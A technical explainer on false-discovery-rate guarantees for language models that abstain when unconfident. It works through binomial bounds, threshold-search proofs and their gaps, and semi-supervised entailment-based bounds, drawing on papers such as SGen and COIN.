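# False-discovery-rate guarantees for language model answers, and what happens when the questions are not i.i.d.

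## Answering only when confident, and the promise about wrong answers

In selective question answering, a program computes a confidence score for each answer a language model generates. It shows the answer if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise shows "I don't know". This is meant to hold back hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The practice comes from classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed list and may abstain when it is unsure.

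The score can be almost anything that tends to be higher for right answers, such as the probability the model assigns to its own wording or how much several sampled answers to the same question agree. But as Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, some confident answers are wrong, and a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. Statisticians have therefore developed methods that use a set of labelled questions to choose the threshold, with a proof that wrong answers stay below a chosen share of the answers given. The proofs depend on an assumption about how the labelled questions relate to the questions users ask later.

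### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions. Here they stand in order of their scores, with a note of whether each answer is right.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

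With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers questions 1 to 5 and says "I don't know" to the rest. One of its five answers is wrong, so the error rate among answers given is 20%. Across all ten questions, the share that receive a wrong answer is 10%. The model's accuracy on all ten, including those the system declined to answer, is 60% whatever the threshold.

That last figure can flatter a bad system. A system that answers one question in a hundred, and always wrongly, gives wrong answers to only 1% of questions, yet nobody should believe a word of it. The false discovery rate (FDR) captures this, because it counts only the answers that the user sees:

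FDR = P(wrong | answered) = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

The probabilities refer to the whole distribution of questions, and the 20% above is only an estimate from five answers. The answer rate, c, is the share of questions that the system answers, here 50%. Multiplying the FDR by c gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which here is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

A higher threshold does not always mean a lower error rate. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 drops question 5, which was right, and keeps question 4, which was wrong, so the error rate rises to one in four. This complicates some of the proofs.

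*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls P(wrong | answered) the FDR, Lin and Dong call it the selection-conditioned error rate, and other papers call it selective risk. Papers call the answer rate "selection efficiency", "retention", "acceptance rate" or "coverage". "Coverage" is ambiguous, because in the neighbouring field of conformal prediction it means the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the right one.

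### The older false discovery rate

The term "false discovery rate" comes from multiple testing, the statistics of running many hypothesis tests at once. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the expected proportion of rejections that are false. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, adapted the idea to prediction problems such as shortlisting job applicants or drug compounds before their outcomes are known. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied it to the outputs of language models. The hypothesis being tested is then "this answer is wrong", and rejecting it means giving the answer to the user.

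In this setting, the system selects which questions to answer from a finite test batch. The batch FDR is the expected value of the fraction of its answers that are wrong, with the fraction set to zero if it answers none. This can differ greatly from P(wrong | answered), which is the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers.

If the system answers nothing in nine batches out of ten and gives a single, wrong answer in the tenth, the batch FDR is 10%, but the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system answered, is 100%. The batch FDR can also be the higher of the two. If half the batches each contain only one answer, which is wrong, and the other half each contain nine answers, all correct, the batch FDR is 50%, but only 10% of the answers are wrong.

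Gui and colleagues recall that Benjamini and Hochberg preferred their definition, which counts an empty selection as zero, because nobody can control the ratio of averages when every hypothesis is true. Similarly, if a model gets every question wrong, P(wrong | answered) equals one for any rule that ever answers, but a rule that hardly ever answers can still have a low batch FDR. Storey (2003), in *The positive false discovery rate*, modified the batch FDR so that empty selections no longer lower it, and showed that under a mixture model the modified quantity equals a posterior probability with the same form as P(wrong | answered). Batch FDR and P(wrong | answered) are usually close when every batch contains many answers.

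### Choosing the threshold from labelled questions

To set the threshold, someone builds a calibration set by collecting n questions, having the model answer them, computing the scores, and labeling each answer right or wrong. A selection rule is a function that decides whether to give the model's answer to a new question or abstain. The simplest rule compares the answer's score with the threshold.

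A low observed error share on a few answers is weak evidence that a threshold's true FDR is low, so a sound method for picking the threshold has to allow for luck in the calibration set. In the table, a threshold of 0.90 leaves three answers and no errors. But if the true FDR at that threshold were 25%, all three answers would still be right with probability 0.75³, about 42%.

The target level ε is the highest FDR the user will tolerate. The confidence parameter δ is the highest allowed probability, over possible calibration sets, that the method picks a rule whose FDR exceeds ε. Lee and colleagues use ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02 by default. If a hundred teams each drew their own calibration set and ran a method with that guarantee, on average at most two would end up with a rule that is wrong in more than a quarter of its answers. δ therefore applies to the draw of the calibration set and is not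 the probability that a particular answer is wrong.

Any system can meet any ε by always abstaining, so a method looks for the rule with the highest answer rate among those it can certify. Gui and colleagues instead measure usefulness by power, the share of the model's right answers that the system actually gives. In the table, a threshold of 0.75 gives four of the six right answers, a power of 67%. The quality of the score mainly affects usefulness. The guarantees hold however the score is produced, even if it is poor, but a poor score mixes right and wrong answers so thoroughly that the system must abstain on most questions to stay under ε.

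### What counts as wrong

Everything so far assumes that someone can judge whether an answer is right. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers require a criterion for correctness, and the guarantee applies to errors as that criterion defines them.

The simplest criterion is exact match with a reference answer. Lee and colleagues give an example of why it fails. Asked who plays Draco Malfoy, a model answered that the actor is Tom Felton. The reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies", so exact match counts the model's correct answer as an error. A method that relies on exact match will reject good answers to reduce an error rate that is largely due to differences in wording.

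Their alternative is textual entailment, a concept from natural language inference research. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis is true given the premise. They take the generated answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, so an answer is correct if it entails the reference. The entailment label marks whether the answer is correct. Human annotators supply these labels, which makes them expensive, and the method of Lee and colleagues is designed to work with few of them.

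The direction of entailment matters, because "the film came out on 25 December 2008" entails "the film came out in 2008", but not the reverse. A strict annotator would therefore mark the answer "2008" as wrong when the reference gives the full date. Yet Lee and colleagues list such an answer, about the film *Benjamin Button*, as correct. Most people would probably agree, since the question asked only when the film came out. But the example shows that a proven bound on the FDR only limits disagreement with the labels, which involve human judgement.

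In their question-answering experiments, Gui and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a criterion that is easier to apply. It measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They count an answer as acceptable if it scores at least 0.3 against the reference. If the reference is "Thomas Andrew Felton", the answer "Tom Felton" shares one word with it and scores 0.4, so it passes. The wrong answer "Andrew Garfield" also shares one word and passes with the same score, and no later statistical method can correct that label. Lin and Dong require the chosen criterion to be fixed before calibration and kept the same during evaluation, since changing it changes which answers count as errors.

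### Independent draws, exchangeable draws and shifts

A calibration set is informative about future questions only if the two resemble each other in a precise sense. The strongest common assumption is that all questions, calibration and future, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. For example, questions picked at random from a very large log of user questions are i.i.d. if no pick affects another. A calibration set made up of one user's twenty follow-up questions about a single film contains far less information than twenty independent picks would, because if the model gets one of them wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too.

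Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that the joint distribution of the draws be the same in any order. Suppose we shuffle the ten questions in the table and draw two without replacement. The draws are not independent, because the second answer is wrong with probability 3/9 if the first was wrong and 4/9 if the first was right. But they are exchangeable, because "right, then wrong" has probability 6/10 × 4/9, which equals the 4/10 × 6/9 probability of "wrong, then right". The same holds when a researcher randomly splits one dataset into a calibration part and a test part. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the shuffled dataset is exchangeable without being i.i.d. The batch guarantee of Gui and colleagues needs only exchangeability. Lee and colleagues assume i.i.d. draws and acknowledge as a limitation that this assumption can fail in practice.

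One standard type of violation is covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance that the model answers a given question correctly does not. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are about films and 20% are about medicine. The system answers the same fraction of each, and its answers are wrong 5% of the time on films and 25% of the time on medicine. The FDR is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%, within a target of 10%. If the system is then used in a clinic, where the proportions are reversed, the FDR rises to 21%.

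Under concept shift, the chance of a correct answer to the same question changes. For example, if a model learned last year who a country's prime minister was, an election can make its answer wrong. The model still gives the same answer with the same confidence score, so the answer still passes the threshold. Replacing the model has a similar effect, even if the facts don't change. The correctness labels used for calibration apply to one model's answers, so the threshold carries no guarantee for a different model.

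### Four kinds of guarantee

Methods differ in what they prove, and papers do not always make the difference easy to see. The guarantees on offer are these:

- Under a high-probability guarantee, the rule chosen from the calibration set has an FDR of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set.
- Under an average guarantee, the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system answered, is at most ε once one averages over all possible calibration sets as well as over future questions.
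- Under a batch guarantee, the batch FDR is at most ε, where the expectation runs over both the calibration set and the batch of test questions.
- Under an asymptotic guarantee, the FDR is at most ε in the limit as the calibration set grows, with no firm claim about any particular size.

Lee and colleagues offer the high-probability kind of guarantee, which machine-learning theorists call PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers the same kind. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, aim for the average kind and state that it does not cover every threshold a calibration set might produce.

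This difference matters to someone who will calibrate once and then deploy. Suppose ε is 10%, and half of all calibration sets produce a rule with an FDR of 2% while the other half produce one with 18%, at equal answer rates. The average is 10%, so the average guarantee holds, but an operator has an even chance of getting the 18% rule. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 would exclude this case, but it does not imply the average guarantee. If 95% of calibration sets give an FDR of 10% and the other 5% give 60%, again at equal answer rates, the high-probability guarantee holds but the average is 12.5%.

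Papers often call a guarantee "finite-sample", meaning that it is valid at the actual n, whether that is 200 or 20,000, and not only as n grows. Lin and Dong state that their guarantee is asymptotic. Their method adds a small safety margin that shrinks with n, but they do not claim that the margin suffices at any given size. With a finite-sample guarantee, a small calibration set reduces the number of questions the system answers instead of weakening the guarantee, because there is too little evidence to certify a lenient threshold. With very few labels, the method may certify no threshold at all, and the system then responds "I don't know" to every question.

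## Proof for a confidence threshold: counting errors among accepted answers

The high-probability guarantee relies on an old problem in statistics, which is to find an upper bound on the probability of an event that happened k times in m independent trials. Here each accepted answer is a trial, and the event is that the answer is wrong. For a single threshold, the proof takes a few lines. Choosing the threshold is harder because the same labels are used to choose it and to test it.

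### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose we fix a threshold τ before collecting any calibration data. For calibration question i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the score reaches τ and 0 otherwise, and let Eᵢ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The system accepts m of the n calibration answers, and k of those m are wrong. Let R be the unknown true FDR at τ, P(E = 1 | A = 1).

1. The model, the score and the labelling criterion stay the same throughout, so the pair (Aᵢ, Eᵢ) depends on question i alone. The questions are i.i.d., so the pairs are i.i.d. too.
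2. Now take as given which questions the system accepted. By independence, nothing about the other questions changes the chance that a particular accepted answer is wrong. By identical distribution, that chance is the same for every accepted answer, namely R.
3. Given m, the number of errors k therefore has a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R.
4. Define the binomial upper bound U(k; m, δ) as the largest error probability θ at which m trials would still produce k or fewer errors with probability at least δ. If m = 0 or k = m, set U = 1. The probability of k or fewer errors falls as θ grows, so U can lie below R only if k is so low that R itself gives a count that low a probability under δ. Let k* be the highest such count. The bound fails exactly when k ≤ k*, and by the choice of k* this has probability less than δ.
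5. Step 4 holds for each value of m, but m is random. Averaging over it gives P(U < R) = Σ P(m) · P(U < R | m) ≤ δ · Σ P(m) = δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the true FDR at τ is no higher than U. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this argument for image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), conditioning on the number of accepted examples and then averaging over it. U is the Clopper–Pearson bound, computed as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution.

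Applying the result to a user's question after the proof requires identical distribution again, because R describes the distribution that produced the calibration questions, and the user's question must come from that same distribution. The questions can differ in difficulty, as long as the probability of drawing a hard one is the same each time.

The proof uses independence in step 3. If R is 5%, the probability of 59 right answers in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. If the 59 questions were copies of one question, that probability would be 95%, and a perfect record would be almost no evidence of a lower error rate. Real datasets contain milder repetition, which a later section discusses.

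### How many answers the bound needs

In the ten-question example, the threshold of 0.75 accepted five answers, one of them wrong. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 66%. The threshold of 0.90 accepted three answers, all correct, but its bound is 63%, so neither bound is useful.

With no errors at all, the bound has a simple form. The probability of m right answers in a row is (1 − θ)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ gives U = 1 − δ^(1/m). For U to be at most ε, m must be at least

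ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 58.4, so the system must accept at least 59 calibration answers and get every one right. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers and two errors raise it to 124. Only accepted answers count, so if the system answers half of all questions, getting 59 takes about 118 labelled questions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). It is valid but loose when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation at an error rate of 5% as at 50%. With 50 errors among 1,000 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, the exact binomial bound is about 6.3% and Hoeffding's is 8.9%. With no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 600 answers with Hoeffding's bound and 59 with the exact one. Lin and Dong found that their asymptotic method accepted about 6 percentage points more answers than a Hoeffding-based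 method on one dataset and about 7 points more on another. Some of that advantage may come from the looseness of Hoeffding's bound.

### Why a stricter threshold can have a higher error rate

The obvious way to use the bound is to compute it at many thresholds and keep the lowest one that passes. Whether this is safe depends partly on how the true FDR changes with the threshold.

Raising the threshold from τ₁ to τ₂ removes the answers whose scores lie between the two. The FDR at τ₁ is a weighted average of the FDR at τ₂ and the error rate among the removed answers. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the FDR only if the removed answers have a higher error rate than those that remain. Suppose the system accepts 500 answers at a threshold of 0.80. Of these, 100 score above 0.95, and 10 of those 100 are wrong because the model assigns high confidence to some popular misconceptions. The other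 400 include 16 errors, or 4%. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore increases the error rate from 26/500 = 5.2% to 10/100 = 10%.

Lee and colleagues prove that the FDR never rises with the threshold if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that a fraction t of the answers with score t are right. Lowering the threshold then adds answers with a higher error rate than those already accepted. Lee and colleagues note that calibrating language models' scores this well remains an open problem. Many scores are probably close enough to calibrated that the FDR falls as the threshold rises over most of their range, but a rise in the FDR is plausible and hard to detect among the few answers at the very top.

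### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, finds a threshold by binary search. It sorts the n calibration examples by score and starts with the threshold at the middle score. If the binomial upper bound there is below ε, it moves to a lower threshold, which accepts more answers. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes s = ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, or 10 for 1,000 examples. To account for checking several thresholds, the algorithm computes each bound at level δ/s instead of δ.

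This relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of s bounds fails with probability at most δ/s, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified about 93.5% of them correctly. They used roughly 5,000 images to choose the threshold and the same number to test it, with δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the resulting classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The test error also stayed below the computed bound at the other five targets they tried, from 2% to 6%.

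SGen-Sup, the simpler of the two methods that Lee and colleagues propose, applies the same algorithm to language models and entailment labels. (Their other method, SGen-Semi, adds unlabelled questions.) The search again runs for ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps and divides δ by that number. Both algorithms return the last threshold they tried, together with its bound, even if that threshold failed its test. A user therefore has to check that the returned bound is at most ε. If it is higher, the guarantee is weaker than the one requested.

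### When the labels steer the search

The proof for one threshold assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance. In a binary search, each threshold after the first depends on the number of errors found at the earlier ones. The published proof applies the single-threshold result to each visited threshold as if it were fixed, then adds the s failure probabilities.

In general, the correction has to cover every rule the procedure could have ended up with, including those it never tested. Suppose 20 rules each have an FDR slightly above ε, and each is tested at δ = 0.05 on separate calibration answers. If each wrongly passes with probability 5%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who looked through all the labels, picked the rule with the best record and formally tested only that one would have "visited" a single rule, even though any of the 20 could have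 been picked.

A binary search has much less freedom than this, but ten steps can still end at up to 2⁹ = 512 different thresholds. If each threshold can wrongly pass with probability δ/10, the union bound over all of them is about 51δ. At δ = 0.05 this exceeds one, so the bound gives no guarantee.

If the true FDR never rises as the threshold rises, however, dividing by the number of steps does suffice. Suppose the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance. Call a threshold bad if its FDR exceeds ε and good otherwise, so that all the bad thresholds lie below all the good ones. Imagine a second search that knows the true FDRs, moving down from every good threshold and up from every bad one. The labels play no part in its path, which visits at most s thresholds. The real search can leave this path in two ways:

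- A good threshold fails its test through bad luck. The search moves up, where every threshold is good, so it can no longer return a bad one.
- A bad threshold passes its test. This is the error the guarantee is about, but it has to happen at one of the s thresholds on the fixed path, each with probability at most δ/s, so its total probability is at most δ.

This argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a returned threshold whose test passed has an FDR of at most ε. It does not prove Geifman and El-Yaniv's stronger theorem that all the bounds computed along the way hold at once.

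The argument also fails if the FDR rises anywhere as the threshold increases. When a good threshold fails by chance, the search moves on to higher thresholds, some of which may be bad. Each bad threshold could wrongly pass, and the sum did not include that risk. The extra risk is probably small if the rises in FDR are small, but a proof that assumes nothing about the score cannot rely on that.

The proof also has a smaller gap, because the algorithm uses the calibration examples' own scores as thresholds, which makes the thresholds depend on the data even before any labels are used. If the threshold's rank is chosen in advance, such as the hundredth-highest score, and no two scores are equal, leaving the example at the threshold out of the count repairs the proof. The examples strictly above the threshold still behave like independent draws.

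In their proof for SGen-Semi, which uses the same kind of search, Lee and colleagues nearly identify the main problem. They describe the set of rules it considers as "calibration set-dependent" and then condition on the size of that set. This does not remove the dependence, because n already fixes the size and the labels determine which rules are in the set.

No published work appears to discuss this step, and the procedure is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. The paper notes that the binomial bound holds for a fixed threshold, then runs the binary search with δ divided by the number of steps. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee as a theorem without mentioning the issue. *SIFT* (2026), on checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, makes a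 more cautious claim. It requires a "finite predetermined set of candidate thresholds" and guarantees the result only as the number of calibration examples goes to infinity.

### Listing the rules before reading the labels

The simplest safe alternative is to choose N candidate rules before reading any calibration label and compute each bound at level δ/N. By the union bound, all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may look at all the results and pick the passing rule that answers the most questions. This holds however the FDR varies from one rule to the next.

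*ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image classification. Its family of rules contains every combination of scoring method, candidate threshold and calibration set size, all fixed before any label is used. Among the rules whose bound meets the target, it picks the one that accepted the most calibration images. It considers two target levels but needs no extra correction for the second, because the bounds don't depend on the targets. If all the bounds hold, they can be compared with any number of targets.

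A longer list requires only modestly more answers, because the number required grows with the logarithm of N. The table gives the smallest number of accepted answers that can certify a rule at δ = 0.05 when all of them are right.

| Target ε | 1 rule | 23 rules | 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 120 | 194 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 406 | 656 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,224 | 1,976 |

A binary search over 1,000 thresholds divides δ by 10, which at a target of 5% requires 104 answers. Dividing it by 1,000 to cover every threshold requires 194. With several thousand labelled questions, the difference matters little. With a few hundred, it may determine whether any threshold passes, and a shorter list is then the better choice. Twenty well-spaced thresholds lose little compared with a thousand, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. One can choose the spacing by running the model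 on a separate batch of unlabelled questions and looking at the scores.

The 23-rule column comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who built PriceCheck. The system decides whether to give an answer to a competition mathematics problem by running checks on the answer, such as solving the problem again and comparing results. The researchers fixed 23 ways of combining the checks and tested each at level 0.05/23. A rule passes when the probability of so few errors would be at most 0.05/23 if the true error rate were ε. This is equivalent to the upper bound at that level being at most ε.

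PriceCheck was evaluated on 15 splits of a pool of 2,326 answers. At a target error rate of 1.5%, it certified a rule on every split and accepted 76.1% of the answers on average. At 0.5%, it certified a rule on only 5 of the 15 splits, probably because of the sample sizes. Ten of the splits divide the problems in half, which leaves about 1,160 answers for calibration, fewer than the 1,224 needed to certify a rule at 0.5% even with no errors. The other five splits each hold out one of five models' answers for testing, which leaves roughly 1,860 for calibration.

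PriceCheck's p-values also assume that answers are independent, but the pool contains up to five models' attempts at each of 500 problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recompute the bounds with each problem counted once, which gives wider bounds.

### Testing in a fixed order

Testing a list of rules need not require a correction for the number of rules if the order of testing is also fixed in advance. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat choosing a threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds ε, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the candidate. They show that any method which keeps the probability of even one false rejection below δ gives a valid high-probability guarantee. One such method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by N.

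Fixed-sequence testing is another option. Before reading the calibration labels, the user orders the thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest. The procedure tests each threshold in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and returns the last threshold that passed.

Let j be the first threshold in the order whose true FDR exceeds ε. The procedure can return j or any later bad threshold only if j passes its test. The order and the true FDRs determine j, so it doesn't depend on the labels. The single-threshold proof therefore applies, and j passes with probability at most δ. The probability of returning any bad threshold is thus also at most δ.

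The guarantee holds even if the FDR does not always fall as the threshold rises, but a rise in the FDR can stop the procedure early, so it accepts fewer answers. In the example with 500 accepted answers, suppose the target is 6% and the sequence starts at 0.95, where the true FDR is 10%. The first test will probably fail, and the procedure will then stop before reaching 0.80, where the FDR is 5.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points along the order and dividing δ by the number of starting points. They report that in their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more useful settings than the Bonferroni correction, with one starting point or several.

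They also tried a bound that holds for every threshold simultaneously, which lets the user choose any threshold afterwards. It performed poorly, as they expected, because it must also hold for thresholds that nobody would choose.

Starting with the strictest threshold can be a problem because it may accept too few answers to pass any test. In an experiment with 5,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. At their settings of ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, a threshold must accept at least 15 images to pass.

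### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies these bounds to question answering. It accepts an answer if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, and computes either the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's. It then picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is at most ε.

COIN uses the full δ at each threshold. Its formal definition requires the upper bound on the error rate to be at most ε at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, and Wang, Duan and colleagues write that this avoids the need for a correction such as Bonferroni's. They would be right if the list of thresholds were fixed in advance, because the definition would then amount to fixed-sequence testing. But taken literally, the definition hardly ever allows any threshold to be selected, because the strictest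 ones accept only one or two answers. With a single accepted answer, the upper bound is 95% at δ = 0.05 even if that answer is right, so the strictest thresholds fail and the definition rules out all the more lenient ones.

Their description of the method in practice drops the condition on stricter thresholds and takes the most lenient threshold that passes, citing the "near-monotonicity" of the error rate. This searches all thresholds and tests each at the full δ, which neither the union bound nor the fixed-order argument covers. The proof would fail even if the error rate rose steadily with leniency, because several thresholds slightly beyond the acceptable limit could each pass by chance. Starting from a preset threshold that accepts about a hundred answers, and stopping at the first failure, would make the claim correct with little loss.

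Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and TriviaQA, a free-text one. On TriviaQA they counted an answer as right if its automatically measured similarity in meaning to the reference answer exceeded 0.7. They set δ = 0.05 and repeated each experiment over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, usually in equal halves. The average error rate on the test questions stayed below the target throughout, but that average is little evidence of whether a high-probability guarantee holds.

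COIN also accepted more of the correct answers than conformal alignment, the batch method of Gui and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct and a target of 15%, COIN's power was 0.85, which was 0.36 higher than conformal alignment's. The two methods have different guarantees, which may explain part of this gap, rather than their efficiency.

The reported power indirectly shows how often the test error rate exceeded the target, because Wang, Duan and colleagues record a trial's power as zero when that happens. With Vicuna-13B-V1.5 on CommonsenseQA and a target of 25%, COIN had an average power of 0.92 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.79 with the exact bound. Without the zeros, the exact bound's power would be at least as high as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the exact one, so on any given calibration set it leads to an equal or stricter threshold and cannot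 let more right answers through. The test error rate must therefore have exceeded the target with the exact bound in at least about 13 of the 100 trials.

That is more than δ = 5%, but it does not contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the true FDR exceeds ε. The error rate on a finite test set also varies by chance. If the calibration and test halves accept the same number of answers and a threshold's bound only just meets the target, the test half's error rate has about a 12% chance of exceeding the target, by a normal approximation.

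## Proof with few labels: the entailment-based bound

Every bound in the previous section relies on labelled errors. For free-text answers, a person must read each answer and decide whether it entails the reference. SGen-Semi, the more elaborate of Lee and colleagues' two methods, needs these judgements for only part of the calibration set. An entailment classifier, a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another, labels the rest. The classifier makes mistakes, so the proof must account for how much they could distort the measured error rate.

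Every calibration question still needs a reference answer. Here, a question is "unlabelled" if nobody has compared the model's answer with the reference. Question-answering datasets supply thousands of references, so the main expense is having people make the comparisons.

### Pseudo-labels from an entailment classifier

The entailment set of a reference answer contains every text that entails it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about where the Bible mentions Sodom and Gomorrah. The reference is "The book of Genesis mentions Sodom and Gomorrah", and the model answers that the story is in Genesis 19. This answer is more specific than the reference and implies it, so it is in the entailment set. The entailment label e is 1 if the model's answer is in the set and 0 otherwise.

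Nobody can write out the full entailment set, so SGen-Semi estimates it with a classifier. The classifier takes the answer as premise and the reference as hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. The answer's entailment score is one minus the probability of contradiction. The estimated set contains all texts that score at least the entailment threshold τ_E, and the pseudo-label ê is 1 if the model's answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. τ_E is separate from τ, the confidence threshold for showing the answer to the user.

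This score can be high for evasive answers. For example, "A British actor plays Draco Malfoy" does not entail a reference that names Tom Felton, but it should still score highly because it does not contradict the reference. Whether such answers count as right depends on τ_E, which can be set using the human labels.

### An identity for the error rate

Suppose the system gave 200 answers that have both a human label and a pseudo-label.

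| | Classifier: right (ê = 1) | Classifier: wrong (ê = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: right (e = 1) | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Human: wrong (e = 0) | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

All probabilities below are conditional on the system having answered. A wrong answer has either ê = 1 or ê = 0, and an answer that the classifier rejects is either right or wrong:

P(e = 0) = P(e = 0, ê = 1) + P(e = 0, ê = 0)

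P(ê = 0) = P(e = 1, ê = 0) + P(e = 0, ê = 0).

Subtracting one line from the other removes the shared term and leaves

P(e = 0) = P(e = 0, ê = 1) − P(e = 1, ê = 0) + P(ê = 0).

This is Lemma 1 of Lee and colleagues. The FDR equals the false entailment rate, minus the false non-entailment rate, plus the pseudo-labelled error rate. Each rate is a share of all accepted answers, so the 6 wrong answers that the classifier passes give a false entailment rate of 6/200, or 3%, although they are 15% of the 40 wrong answers. The table gives 6/200 − 10/200 + 44/200 = 3% − 5% + 22% = 20%, which matches the 40 wrong answers out of 200.

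The pseudo-labelled error rate needs no human labels, so it can be estimated precisely from thousands of unlabelled answers. The other two rates measure how the classifier's labels differ from the human ones, so estimating them requires human labels.

Someone who trusted the classifier outright would report 22%, which is cautious only by chance. If the classifier had instead passed ten wrong answers and rejected six right ones, they would have reported 18% while the FDR was still 20%. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) tested this shortcut on image classification in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*. They built sets of candidate labels meant to contain the right one at least 85% of the time, and treated the guesses of a classifier with about 81% accuracy as true labels. The guarantee failed because the guesses hid some of the errors.

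### Bounding the three rates

SGen-Semi sets a ceiling ε_E on the false entailment rate and searches for the lowest τ_E at which the binomial upper bound on the rate stays under that ceiling. The search uses the labelled answers that the system accepted. With the 200 answers in the table and a failure probability of 0.0125, a ceiling of 7% allows at most six wrong answers in the estimated entailment set. Lee and colleagues take this step from the variant of conformal prediction that has a high-probability guarantee.

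This search also uses the labels, but it avoids the problem that affected the search for a confidence threshold. Raising τ_E can only remove answers from the estimated set, so the true false entailment rate and the observed count of errors both fall or stay the same. If any threshold with a true rate above ε_E passes the test, the highest such threshold also passes, because it has no more errors. The distribution alone determines which threshold that is, so the proof for a single threshold applies without dividing δ by the number of steps. This argument does not work for the FDR, which can rise as the threshold rises, as the previous section showed.

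The false non-entailment rate is subtracted, so it needs a lower bound. The lower binomial bound is the smallest probability still compatible with a count as high as the one observed. For 10 cases in 200 at a failure probability of 0.0125, it is about 2.2%.

Suppose the system also accepted 5,000 unlabelled answers and the classifier rejected 1,100 of them. Because these answers were not used to choose τ_E, the number rejected is binomial given the labelled data. The upper bound on the pseudo-labelled error rate is then 23.2%, at a failure probability of 0.025.

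By the union bound, all three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − (0.0125 + 0.0125 + 0.025) = 95%. The FDR is then at most 7.0% − 2.2% + 23.2% = 28.0%.

The proof of this step (Lemma 2) has a gap. It uses the same labelled answers to choose τ_E and to bound the false non-entailment rate, but treats the estimated set as fixed when it computes that bound. The error is probably small, because the choice of τ_E depends mostly on the wrong answers' scores, while the false non-entailment count concerns right answers. A cautious user can either split the labelled answers between the two tasks or replace the false non-entailment rate with zero, which is valid because a rate is never negative. In the example, using zero raises the bound to 30.2%.

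Lowering the ceiling ε_E raises τ_E, which excludes more wrong answers from the estimated set but also more right ones. SGen-Semi therefore tries Q ceilings, five in the experiments, and keeps the one with the lowest total bound. Lemma 3 accounts for this choice. Let δ_E be the failure probability allotted to the two rates that need human labels, and δ_S the one allotted to the pseudo-labelled error rate. The lemma is stated with confidence 1 − δ_E/Q − δ_S/Q, which would mean that trying more ceilings makes the result more certain. Its proof supports 1 − δ_E − δ_S instead, because each ceiling is allotted failure probabilities δ_E/Q and δ_S/Q, which sum to δ_E + δ_S over the Q ceilings.

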